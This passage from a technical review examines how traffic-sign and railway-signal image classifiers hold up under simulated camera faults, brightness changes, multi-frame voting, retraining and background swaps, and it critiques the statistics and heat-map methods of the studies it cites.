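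InceptionV3 did especially badly with noise. On GTSRB, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing (12.5% with eight categories) at noise level 0.6 on a scale that went up to 5. BSI's pre-trained network had the same design and was also trained on GTSRB, yet it scored 98.8% for Gaussian noise. The two tests used different kinds of noise and probably very different amounts, so the results don't contradict each other.

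The team tested eight brightness levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5, 6, 7.5, 10 and 15), where 1 is the unaltered picture. Accuracy hardly changed between 0.3 and 1.5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The team tested nothing between 1.5 and 6, so the drop at the bright end could begin anywhere in that gap.

The levels appear to be values of the factor $\beta$ in the brightness formula. If so, a white sign face with pixel value 160 and black digits with value 40 become 255 and 240 at level 6. At level 7.5 both become 255, so the digits disappear. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that even people may not recognise a sign in a nearly black or nearly white image. So at the ends of the scale, the brightness change no longer preserves the label for many signs.

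### Three frames instead of one

A car's camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, so the software can use several images to recognise it. *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows*, an earlier paper from the same group, reported perfect recognition of unaltered signs in all three datasets with windows of two or more images. The 2022 study tested whether these windows also help with camera faults.

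For each frame, the network computes a list of probabilities, one per category. With three frames and eight categories, this gives 24 numbers, which a second, simpler classifier uses to make the final decision. In most cases the best second classifier was k-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar lists in the training data and takes the most common label among them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the worst setting of each fault. Three cameras took the three frames of each Belgian sign at the same moment, while the frames of each German or Italian sign were consecutive.

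| Fault | GTSRB, 1 frame | GTSRB, 3 frames | DITS, 1 frame | DITS, 3 frames | BelgiumTSC, 1 frame | BelgiumTSC, 3 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59 | 93 | 36 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Cracked lens | 47 | 89 | 61 | 78 | 47 | 53 |
| Noise | 42 | 62 | 32 | 40 | 23 | 23 |
| Ice | 73 | 98 | 36 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| No colour | 86 | 99 | 81 | 97 | 60 | 65 |
| Blur | 95 | 100 | 78 | 79 | 86 | 88 |
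| Dead pixels | 88 | 100 | 85 | 93 | 94 | 97 |

Using three frames helped a lot on GTSRB, moderately on DITS and only slightly on BelgiumTSC. Adding frames was more effective than adding networks. For the worst cracked lens on GTSRB, combining two or three networks on a single frame raised the result from 47% to 54%, while using three frames raised it to 89%.

A simple majority vote shows why the gains are so uneven. If each of three frames fails independently with probability $q$, the vote fails with probability

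$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

With $q = 10\%$ the vote fails 2.8% of the time, but with $q = 60\%$ it fails 65% of the time. So voting helps when most frames are right and makes things worse when most are wrong. These figures assume independent frames, but here every frame in a window had the same fault. A second classifier can do better than a plain vote, but it can't recover information missing from all three frames.

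An extra frame can even make the result worse. In one Belgian example, AlexNet gave the right category 99.9% confidence in two views of a diamond-shaped sign, but a third, blurred view looked more like a stop sign. The second classifier wrongly chose "stop sign" when given all three views, but was correct when given only the first two.

The test may understate how much using several frames helps with cracked lenses and dirt. The software laid the crack over the cropped picture of the sign, so the crack moved with the sign from frame to frame. On a real camera, the crack stays in one part of the image and the sign moves past it as the car approaches, so some frames are likely to show the sign clearly.

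The results look better than they are because each figure is for the classifier that did best on that fault. The single-frame figures are also the best of only three networks, while the three-frame figures are the best of 18 combinations of network and second classifier, so part of the gain from using three frames may come from having more candidates.

The perfect scores also come from fewer cases than the dataset's size suggests. The team's 12,570 GTSRB test pictures form 419 sequences of 30 frames, and the accuracies for three frames differ by multiples of about 1/419, which suggests one decision per sequence. With no errors in 419 decisions, the true error rate could be as high as 0.7% (at 95% confidence). The error rate for single unaltered frames was 0.65%, so the perfect score on clean signs is weak evidence of improvement. The gains under faults, such as from 59% to 93% for brightness,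 are much too large to be chance.

### Retraining on the faults

Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, then added the faults to the training data. For each dataset, they trained the three networks once on ordinary pictures, with the usual rescaling and shifting, and once on a set that also contained the 103 altered versions. All the networks classified single frames. The table again shows the best network's accuracy in each case, at the worst setting, before and after retraining.

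| Fault | GTSRB | DITS | BelgiumTSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% → 99% | 36% → 46% | 32% → 67% |
| Cracked lens | 47% → 90% | 61% → 95% | 47% → 100% |
| Noise | 42% → 100% | 32% → 65% | 23% → 86% |
| Ice | 73% → 100% | 36% → 89% | 60% → 98% |
| No colour | 86% → 100% | 81% → 98% | 60% → 99% |
| Blur | 95% → 100% | 78% → 98% | 86% → 100% |
| Dead pixels | 88% → 100% | 85% → 99% | 94% → 100% |

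In nearly every case, using one frame with retraining worked better than using three frames without retraining. The clearest exception was brightness on DITS, where one frame with retraining reached 46% and three frames without it reached 49%.

Retraining also reduced errors on unaltered pictures, from 82 to 0 on GTSRB, from 46 to 9 on DITS and from 7 to 3 on BelgiumTSC. This is reassuring for developers who worry that training on damaged pictures would make a network worse on good ones. But the faults may not explain all of the improvement. Every network went through its training data ten times, and the retrained ones had at least fifty times as many pictures. A longer training run on ordinary pictures might have removed some of the same errors.

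The heat maps in the two studies don't establish why retraining works. The team made them with LIME, which marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to an answer. In 2022 they said AlexNet was robust because it relied on strong features scattered across the sign, so a crack was less likely to cover all of them. In 2023 they said retraining worked because the retrained network relied on a few strong features, while the ordinary one relied on many weak ones. Both explanations credit strong features, but they conflict on whether it helps to have them in many places. The published heat maps cover only a handful of signs, too few to decide between the two explanations.

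### Faults that were missing from training

The team tested the retrained networks on the same 13 faults they had trained on. The training and test signs were different, but the fault settings were the same, so all 15 crack patterns in the test had already appeared in the training data on other signs. A network could score well by learning to ignore those 15 patterns, so we can't tell from this result how it would handle a new one.

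The rotation tests by Engstrom and colleagues and the BSI study both showed a similar dependence on the training data, which suggests that the high scores after retraining apply mainly to the tested changes.

As a partial check in their 2023 study, Atif and colleagues trained 13 more versions of MobileNetV2 on DITS, each on ordinary pictures plus pictures with a single fault, and tested every version on every fault. The table compares the gain from training on the tested fault with the largest gain from training on any one of the other twelve. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy at the worst setting.

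| Tested fault | Accuracy without faults in training | Gain, same fault in training | Largest gain, another fault in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 32% | 36 | none |
| Cracked lens | 57% | 36 | 2 |
| Blur | 75% | 21 | 1 |
| Ice | 30% | 54 | 12 |
| Brightness | 29% | 16 | 7 |
| Dead pixels | 85% | 12 | 7 |
| Lost colour | 79% | 18 | 9 |
| Dirt | 74% | 22 | 12 |
| Rain | 76% | 19 | 11 |
| No demosaicing | 73% | 23 | 17 |
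| Banding (stripes) | 72% | 25 | 22 |

Training on a different fault barely helped with noise, cracked lenses or blur. The published results list only improvements, so the cases without a gain may include losses. Dirt was the best substitute for missing demosaicing, and noise was the best for stripes. Each gave most of the benefit of training on the fault itself. Training on stripes, however, brought no gain on noise.

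The objection is therefore mostly right. Retraining makes a network robust to the faults in its training data, but can help very little with a new fault, depending on the fault. The benefit was more general on unaltered pictures, where retraining with each of the 13 faults raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

The check trained models on one fault and tested them on the other twelve, which leaves out an important case. A developer would train on as many faults as possible and worry about one that nobody thought of. Training on twelve faults and testing on the thirteenth would cover this case directly. Variety in the training faults might help, so the single-fault results could be too pessimistic.

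### Discarding pictures that are too damaged

If training can't cover every fault, the software could at least detect unusable pictures. *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compares five strategies on two datasets with simulated camera faults. The strategies included data augmentation, noise removal, detectors for corrupted pictures, and detectors for pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong. The detectors caught a large share of the classifier's errors in advance, but they also rejected pictures that it would have classified correctly.

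The group had built an earlier detector, which was tested on roughly 104,000 Belgian pictures, nearly all with simulated faults. A retrained InceptionV3 network classified 98.8% of them correctly. The detector discarded 1.2% of the pictures, and accuracy on the rest rose to 99.4%. These figures imply that it removed about 660 of the network's 1,240 errors, along with some 620 pictures that the network would have classified correctly.

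Discarding a good frame does little harm if a better one follows a moment later. But if the fault is permanent, such as a cracked lens, the detector may keep discarding frames until the car has passed the sign. The 2025 paper, subtitled *Are We Finally There?*, concludes only that detectors can make sign recognition more reliable.

### Classifiers that cancel out brightness

Developers can also build resistance to a change into the classifier itself, so that the resistance doesn't depend on training examples. *Sensitivity Analysis of Traffic Sign Recognition to Image Alteration* (Rubio, Demoor and colleagues, 2024) compared three classical classifiers with a small neural network on GTSRB. The classical ones partly work this way. They receive a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) rather than the pixels. The HOG records how strong the edges are in each direction in each part of the picture.

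The software then normalises these numbers. If $v$ is the list of edge strengths in one block of the picture and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, the classifier receives

$$f(v) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert_2^2 + \epsilon^2}}.$$

Multiplying every pixel by $\beta$ also multiplies every edge strength by $\beta$, so $v$ becomes $\beta v$. The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it almost cancels out. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same numbers as before, as long as no pixel reaches 255 and the picture isn't so dark that $\epsilon$ matters. The HOG step also discards colour, so a change in saturation has little effect. Patchy light adds new edges, which normalisation doesn't cancel out.

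Rubio and colleagues covered 1% to 10% of each sign with a plain coloured shape, then changed its brightness, saturation and contrast by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The accuracy of the classical methods fell linearly as the alterations increased. The neural network withstood the alterations better, but its overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher.

Neural networks may still have an advantage here. HOG largely cancels out three of the four changes, and the network had only three convolutional layers, far fewer than InceptionV3. The study also applied all four changes together, so its results don't separate the effect of the coloured shape from the effect of brightness. Rubio and colleagues claim only that methods that need less computation can be good enough under certain conditions, and their results support this. They also found that accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain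 amount of training data.

### Why a darkened photograph is not a night photograph

Normalisation can correct for scaled pixel values, but low light also changes a real camera's picture in other ways, among them by adding relative noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and a sensor element that collects $N$ of them on average has a random variation of about $\sqrt{N}$. The variation is 100 photons, or 1% of the signal, when $N$ is 10,000, and 10 photons, or 10%, when $N$ is 100. Multiplying a daytime picture by 0.01 shrinks the signal and the noise together, so the noise stays at 1% of the signal instead of rising to the 10% expected with a hundredth of the light.

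The factor is also misleading because it scales pixel values, not light. Cameras usually store pixel values on a curved scale that gives more of its range to dark tones. A pixel value is roughly proportional to the light raised to the power of 1/2.2, so halving the light reduces the value to about 73% of the original. A tester who sets $\beta = 0.5$ therefore simulates a scene with about 22% of the light.

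Traffic signs reflect headlights back towards the car, so at night a sign can be the brightest object in a dark scene. In the dark, the camera also usually lengthens its exposure, which blurs the sign if the car is moving. Multiplying every pixel value by the same factor darkens the sign and its surroundings together and adds no blur, so a robustness score from that test doesn't measure recognition under either effect.

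### Dividing real photographs by brightness

GTSRB contains photographs taken in very different light, so researchers can sort them by brightness instead of altering the images. They train a network on signs from one brightness group and test it on signs from the other. Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to the method behind this experiment, which he calls model-based robust deep learning.

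In the brightness experiment, networks with ordinary training classified only about 50% of signs correctly across the brightness gap. Using a learned model of lighting raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This model is a second neural network, $G$, that takes a picture $x$ and a setting $\delta$ and generates the same sign in different light. Researchers can train it on two sets of unlabelled photographs, one bright and one dark, that need not show the same signs.

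The classifier then trains on the generated pictures. In the strictest version, each training step looks for the lighting that causes the largest error and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers $w$ to reduce it:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_w(G(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\Delta$ is the range of lighting settings and $\ell$ measures the error. This method is data augmentation, except that $G$ learns how to change the image instead of using a formula, and training uses the worst lighting setting instead of a random one. If bright and dark photographs also differ in noise or blur, $G$ can learn those differences too, which a brightness factor can't reproduce.

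Comparing the 50% with BSI's 93.9% for uniform brightness can't establish that real light is far harder than computed brightness, though that may well be true.

| | BSI | Camera-fault study | Brightness split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | All light levels, plus small computed changes | All light levels | One side of the divide |
| Test pictures | Altered copies | Altered copies | Real photographs from the other side |
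| Measure | Robustness score | Accuracy at the worst of 8 levels | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
| Result without retraining | 93.9% and 96.6% | 59% | About 50% |

The training sets alone could account for much of the difference. BSI's networks learned from both bright and dark signs, while the split removes one of the two from training. The measures also differ, since BSI's robustness score requires a correct answer at every tested level and the split tests each photograph only once. The 59% comes from eight merged categories and a range that extends to nearly white pictures. White signs tend to make brighter pictures than blue ones, so dividing the photographs by brightness also changes the mix of signs in each half.

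A fair comparison would train one network only on the dark half, then test it on real bright photographs and on dark photographs brightened by software to the same average level, with the same mix of classes in both sets. The difference in accuracy would show how much of the difficulty a brightness factor misses.

Generated lighting has also helped detectors find signs at night, a step that comes before classification. *Automated Augmentation with Reinforcement Learning and GANs for Robust Identification* (2019) describes a system that generates night-time, poorly lit and partly hidden versions of training pictures. On night images, precision (the share of detections that are real signs) rose from 0.70 to 0.83, and recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds) rose from 0.66 to 0.71. Most of the benefit was in fewer false alarms, which fell from about 28 to 15 for every 100 real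 signs, while missed signs fell from 34 to 29.

Tests with production cars are realistic because they use real cameras, light and software. In one, 17 vehicles from 14 brands drove past speed-limit and no-overtaking signs on a test field. Accuracy differed between brands, and small changes to a sign's graphic design could reduce it drastically. The cars misread about 5% of unaltered signs, even in controlled conditions. The best networks all had lower error rates on unaltered benchmark pictures, but the cars also had to find the signs before reading them.

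## Changing the background behind a traffic sign

The box a detector draws around a sign nearly always contains some background. An upright triangular sign fills half of the tightest box around it, and sky, trees or house fronts fill the rest. BSI found similar backgrounds behind some of the signs its network misread, but neither its tests nor the camera-fault studies replaced the background.

### Why backgrounds are harder to vary than angles

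Backgrounds cannot be ordered on a single scale the way rotations can. A tester can space test angles evenly across a range of ±15° and find out where the errors begin, but a forest road, a shopping street and a car park at night differ in colour, texture, brightness and the objects they contain. "Robust to new backgrounds" is therefore a less clear claim than "robust to rotations up to 15°", because its meaning depends on which backgrounds the tester happened to collect.

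Replacing a background also requires a mask of the sign, which classification datasets rarely include. Even with a perfect mask, the pasted sign may not match its new background. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatches in lighting direction, shadows, colour tone, scale and perspective. For example, a sign lit from the left looks wrong in a street lit from the right.

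Networks can learn to react to the edges around pasted objects. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, trained detectors on pictures of groceries pasted into indoor scenes and tested them on real kitchen photographs. Without blending at the edges, the detectors scored 65.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms. Producing each scene several times with different blending raised the score to 73.7, probably because the edge was no longer a reliable clue. But one blending method used alone, which smooths the edges and also changes the lighting, lowered the score to 58.4, so smoother edges don't always help. When a test changes the background, pasted edges can cause errors that the tester wrongly blames on the new background.

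### ImageNet-9 and controls for pasting

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, addressed this problem by comparing two kinds of pasted picture. Their benchmark, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. In the "Mixed-Same" version, each object appears on a background from another photograph of the same class. In "Mixed-Rand", the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly measures the effect of the background's class. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network design, after two kinds of training.

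| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap between the mixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Across all the designs tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on only the nine classes. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps.

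The first network lost 19.9 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand, but it already lost 13.9 of those points in Mixed-Same, the control, where the background suits the object. Rough edges and badly cut objects probably account for much of that 13.9-point loss, so a tester who skipped the control would probably overstate the effect of the background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that three newer image encoders lost 6 to 7 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Same, and treats this loss as sensitivity to background, though some of it may come from the pasting.

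Xiao's team also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class. As in the rotation tests, the worst case differs from the average, but here a tester can always add more backgrounds to the search.

A more direct control is to paste each object back onto its own photograph. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with 800 objects and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed this check on a first set of photographs and 14 on a second. On the second set, those 14 had a mean accuracy of 50.3% when object types and background types were paired at random, and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, which included aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li had chosen that pairing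 using 20 other classifiers, so its difficulty carries over to classifiers that were not used to choose it.

### Ordering backgrounds by meaning

Random backgrounds give an overall error rate but can't show whether a model fails in likely places or only in absurd ones. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, built a substitute for the missing scale. Software first lists the things it recognises in each picture, such as "sky" and "tree". It then counts how often these keywords occur together in a large image collection. The strength of the link from keyword $a$ to keyword $b$ is

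$$\text{confidence}(a \to b) = \frac{\text{number of pictures with both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{number of pictures with } a}.$$

Suppose 200 pictures contain a tree, 50 contain a field road and 40 contain both. The link from "tree" to "field road" is then 40/200, or 20%, but the link from "field road" to "tree" is 40/50, or 80%. The two directions differ, so the distance is always measured from the picture under test. Keywords without a direct link can be connected through other keywords, and the distance then depends on the number of steps and the strength of each link.

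For a wildlife warning sign photographed in a forest, a field road would probably be a close background, a shopping street a more distant one and a kitchen a very distant one. The tester can select backgrounds at a range of distances and compare the network's responses for each pair, as Liao's team did earlier with pairs of angles. A network may be good enough for a car if it fails only on kitchen backgrounds, but not if it fails on field roads.

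The team trained 250 networks on ImageNet-9 and drew replacement backgrounds from a collection of 20,000. Three people used plots of each network's responses, ordered by distance, to grade it as invariant, borderline or not invariant. An automatic assessor agreed with the majority grade for about 80% of the networks, compared with 64% when it used only worst-case accuracy. This suggests that software can imitate the graders, but it doesn't show that their grades predict failures outside the test.

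The method discards backgrounds that contain the same kind of object as the one under test. With traffic signs, this could remove many real streets, because they already have signs. The distances also reflect how often things appear together in the image collection, which may differ from how often they appear together on the road.

### Six sets of rendered traffic signs

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered each sign inside a three-dimensional scene instead of pasting it onto a background. The team, mainly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, used software from an earlier project, *Synset Signset Germany*. A network trained on that project's artificial pictures had reached over 98% accuracy on real GTSRB photographs.

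The researchers used the German road traffic regulations to decide whether each sign is most likely to stand in a town, in the countryside or in either. In the correlated datasets, signs appear in their likely surroundings, so a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the uncorrelated datasets, the software chose surroundings at random. The backgrounds came from 70 urban and 70 rural panoramas.

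Each kind of dataset exists at three levels of camera variation. At the frontal level, the camera always faces the sign squarely. The sideways angle varies with a standard deviation of 13.3° at the medium level and 26.6° at the high level. Each of the six datasets has 41,000 training and 49,200 test pictures, spread evenly over 82 sign classes (500 training and 600 test pictures per class).

The team trained ConvNeXt-Small, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny and the older ResNet50 on each dataset. They tested every network on correlated and uncorrelated pictures with the same level of camera variation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 100 passes through the training data, averaged over three training runs. "U" stands for uncorrelated surroundings and "C" for correlated ones. The training data comes before the arrow and the test data after.

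| Network | Camera variation | U → U | U → C | C → U | C → C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Frontal | 99.83 | 99.88 | 99.80 | 99.89 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 99.84 | 99.84 | 99.81 | 99.85 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 99.38 | 99.34 | 99.30 | 99.35 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frontal | 99.80 | 99.85 | 99.75 | 99.86 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 99.82 | 99.82 | 99.78 | 99.83 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 99.31 | 99.28 | 99.24 | 99.31 |
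| ResNet50 | Frontal | 99.77 | 99.81 | 99.74 | 99.83 |
| ResNet50 | Medium | 99.77 | 99.75 | 99.73 | 99.78 |
| ResNet50 | High | 99.21 | 99.15 | 99.20 | 99.19 |

When networks trained on correlated surroundings were tested on uncorrelated ones, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.11 percentage points, for ConvNeXt-Tiny with a frontal camera. That is about 54 more errors in 49,200 pictures. The accuracy of networks trained on uncorrelated surroundings rose or fell by at most 0.06 points when they were tested on correlated ones.

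The raw drop is partly due to the test pictures. With a frontal camera, even networks trained on random surroundings did 0.04 to 0.05 points worse on the uncorrelated test set, so that set was slightly harder for some other reason. Subtracting this difference leaves about 0.04 to 0.10 points as the effect of correlated training. The effect has the same sign in all nine rows, so it is probably real, but it is tiny. Going from medium to high camera variation lowered scores by about half a point, at least five times as much.

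Correlated training also had a small benefit when the surroundings matched at test time, scoring 0.01 to 0.04 points higher than uncorrelated training in every row. Sielemann and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 for this advantage, but their calculation treats the best and final versions of each training run as separate evidence, so the p-value probably overstates the certainty. When the surroundings were random, correlated training scored 0.01 to 0.08 points lower than uncorrelated training.

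Changing the background was unlikely to have a large effect in this experiment. Telling 82 classes apart takes about 6.4 bits of information ($\log_2 82$), and knowing whether a scene is urban or rural provides at most one bit. The networks also got nearly every picture right from the sign alone. Surroundings might matter more for faded, snow-covered or distant signs. The team suggests adding rain, snow, fog and more occlusion.

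The experiment changed the lighting on the sign as well as the background, because each panorama also lights the sign in front of it. Of the panoramas taken at night, 13 were urban and 4 were rural. In the correlated datasets, a network could therefore have used the sign's darkness as a weak clue that it was in a town.

### How much importance SHAP and GradCAM give the background

Engineers measure accuracy to see whether a background causes errors. They also look at heat maps, and often take a bright background in the map as a sign of faulty learning. Sielemann and colleagues tested this assumption with two common methods.

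SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It hides different combinations of patches and measures how much the network's score rises, on average, when it reveals a given patch. Suppose the score is 10 with everything hidden, 70 with only the sign visible, 20 with only the background visible and 90 with both. Revealing the sign raises the score by 60 or 70, depending on whether the background is already visible, so the sign's SHAP value is the average, 65. Revealing the background raises it by 10 or 20, so the background's value is 15, which is 19% of the total of 80.

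The team divided each picture into 49 patches. The patches can be combined in about 563 trillion ways, so the software estimated the values from 1,000 samples per picture. GradCAM instead uses the network's internal signals. It takes a late layer that still preserves positions in the picture, calculates how strongly each of the layer's feature maps affects the score, and adds the maps together, each weighted by that effect.

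For both methods, the team calculated the pixel ratio, the share of positive importance that falls on the sign:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{sign}} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(a_i, 0)},$$

where $a_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. The table gives the remainder, $1 - r$, which is the background's share in percent. All figures are for the same 16,400 frontal pictures with correlated surroundings.

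| Network | Camera variation in training | SHAP, U | SHAP, C | GradCAM, U | GradCAM, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Frontal | 34.1 | 36.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 34.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 35.6 | 36.1 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frontal | 36.4 | 38.1 | 18.5 | 31.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 36.4 | 37.5 | 18.4 | 29.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 35.7 | 37.1 | 15.6 | 23.3 |
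| ResNet50 | Frontal | 25.8 | 26.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| ResNet50 | Medium | 26.4 | 27.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| ResNet50 | High | 26.3 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

Correlated training increased the background's share of importance in eight of nine cases with SHAP and seven of nine with GradCAM. The increase was at most 2.6 percentage points with SHAP but reached 12.8 with GradCAM. According to SHAP, the background accounted for about a quarter to a third of the importance even in networks trained on random backgrounds, which had no link to the sign.

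GradCAM attributes a larger share of importance to the background for ConvNeXt-Small than for ConvNeXt-Tiny in every row, while SHAP shows the reverse. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background importance rises with network size, but in their results this holds only for GradCAM.

The choice of signs affected the background's SHAP share more than the surroundings did. When the team trained networks on only circular, only triangular or only rectangular signs, that share fell by 2.7 to 8.0 points, probably because a network that has to tell triangles from circles benefits from the outline, where the sign meets the background. These networks also had only 25 classes to learn, so shape may not explain the whole change.

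The shape of the sign may explain part of the background's share. With ConvNeXt-Small, the share was 26% to 28% for rectangular signs, 33% to 35% for circular ones and 38% to 42% for triangular ones. The background area inside the bounding box increases in the same order, because a rectangle fills the box, a circle fills 79% of it and a triangle fills 50%. Smaller patches increased the background's share but did not change the order of the shapes.

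### Shortcut or evidence

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, assume that only the object determines the correct label. Any link between label and background is then spurious, and a network that uses it has taken a shortcut. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a collection of water and land birds pasted onto water or land scenes. In about 5% of the training pictures, the bird and the scene don't match. Without these pictures, an ordinary network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and scene fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Training with automatically swapped backgrounds raised it to about 92%.

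Shortcuts of this kind also occur in large general models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When a picture had railway tracks in the background, CLIP often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train", even if the picture showed an unrelated object. Its most frequent answers for road backgrounds included "street sign".

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against calling every such link spurious, because context can help when the object is unclear. They compared networks on whole pictures and on pictures cropped to the object. On a test of dog breeds with deliberately misleading backgrounds, training and testing on crops raised accuracy from 37.9% to 94.3%. On a collection of fungi, which grow in characteristic places, it lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, although imprecise cropping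 may have contributed. ImageNet-9 also gives an idea of how much accuracy a network can lose by ignoring context. Training on randomly mixed backgrounds raised a network's accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered it on original pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%.

Traffic signs fit neither position neatly. A warning about children has the same meaning in a forest as outside a school, so the surroundings should never change the correct label. But rules and habits determine where signs stand, so the surroundings are evidence of which sign is likely to be there. If $s$ is the appearance of the sign and $b$ the background, and the two are independent for a given class, the odds are

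$$\frac{P(\text{wildlife} \mid s, b)}{P(\text{children} \mid s, b)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{wildlife})}{P(s \mid \text{children})} \times \frac{P(\text{wildlife} \mid b)}{P(\text{children} \mid b)}.$$

Suppose wildlife warnings are nine times as common as warnings about children on rural roads. If a faded sign's appearance alone favours children by 2 to 1, adding the rural background makes the odds 4.5 to 1 in favour of wildlife, so wildlife is the best guess. If a clear sign's appearance favours children by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are still about 111 to 1 in favour of children. A network that answers "wildlife" anyway relies on weak evidence from the background over strong evidence from the sign, which is a harmful shortcut. The nine-to-one ratio also has to hold where the car drives, so context that helps in one operational design domain can mislead in another.

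A heat map measures how much the background contributes to a network's output, but it can't show whether that contribution is justified. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background importance also reflects the data and the task, and that engineers should look for its cause before calling it a fault. This qualifies the premise of *Synset Signset Germany* that a good explanation mainly highlights the sign. In that study, as motion blur increased, the pixel ratio of a ResNet-18 fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and its robustness fell from 0.90 to 0.84. So the ratio may still be a useful warning when one network's input gets worse, even if it can't rank different networks.

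### What a pass mark should measure

A limit on background importance would be a poor pass mark. If an assessor set the limit at 30% of total importance, ResNet50 would pass with both SHAP and GradCAM, and ConvNeXt-Small would fail with both. ConvNeXt-Tiny would fail with SHAP, but five of its six versions would pass with GradCAM. Yet ResNet50 was the least accurate of the three in every condition, including the tests with random surroundings.

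A better criterion is how many signs the network gets wrong because the background changed. The assessor would compare accuracy in likely and unlikely surroundings. If the pictures are composites, the assessor would first paste each sign back onto its own background as a control. Clear and degraded signs need separate limits, since context should make almost no difference to how the network classifies a clear sign but may reasonably change how it classifies a faded one.

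Each class also needs its own limit. ConvNeXt-Tiny's 54 extra errors would be negligible if spread over 82 classes, but if they all fell on one class, they would affect 9% of its 600 test pictures, and the average would still be 99.75%.

The assessor also has to fix the set of backgrounds in advance. Nearly any network might fail if it is scored on its worst case and the search for backgrounds is unlimited, as the 87.5% in ImageNet-9 suggests. Semantic distance could help limit the set to plausible places, while a fixed pairing like Li's would give every manufacturer the same test. Neither method sets the acceptable number of errors, which depends on what the car does after misreading a sign.

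## Railway light signals and the limits of label-preserving changes

Unlike a traffic sign, which keeps the same meaning for years, a railway light signal changes its meaning whenever different lamps come on, so a classifier has to identify the colour, number and arrangement of a few bright spots. Several image changes that don't affect a traffic sign's meaning turn one railway signal into another.

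### The signal-reading task and FRSign

On many lines, train drivers still read trackside signals by eye. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that would take over this task. Its classifier receives one colour image and a box around a signal, and must identify which lamps are lit. Picard and colleagues put railway signalling at safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

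The main public dataset for this task is FRSign (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020), which contains 105,352 images from 393 video sequences. Two cameras in the driver's cab recorded them on a train that ran twice a month between Villeneuve-Saint-Georges and Montereau, near Paris. The images show six types of French signal panel. The simplest has two lamps side by side, while the most complex, panel H, can show up to 18 states.

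On French railways, a yellow light usually warns the driver that the next signal is red, because a ten-car train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop. If the recognition system misreads the yellow as green, the train may reach the red signal too fast to stop in time.

### Why video sequences have to stay together

FRSign has on average 268 images per sequence, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Suppose a developer picks 20% of the images at random for testing. For a test image from the middle of a sequence, the chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set is

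$$1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%.$$

The network could then score well by remembering the neighbour. Picard and colleagues warn that such a split can make test results too optimistic.

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, therefore kept each sequence entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Three standard networks correctly classified 85%, 90% and 92% of the test images into six classes of signal state. Fel trained them to compare methods of explaining networks, not to reach the highest accuracy. Fel gives no result for a random split, so it is unclear how much one would have inflated these figures.

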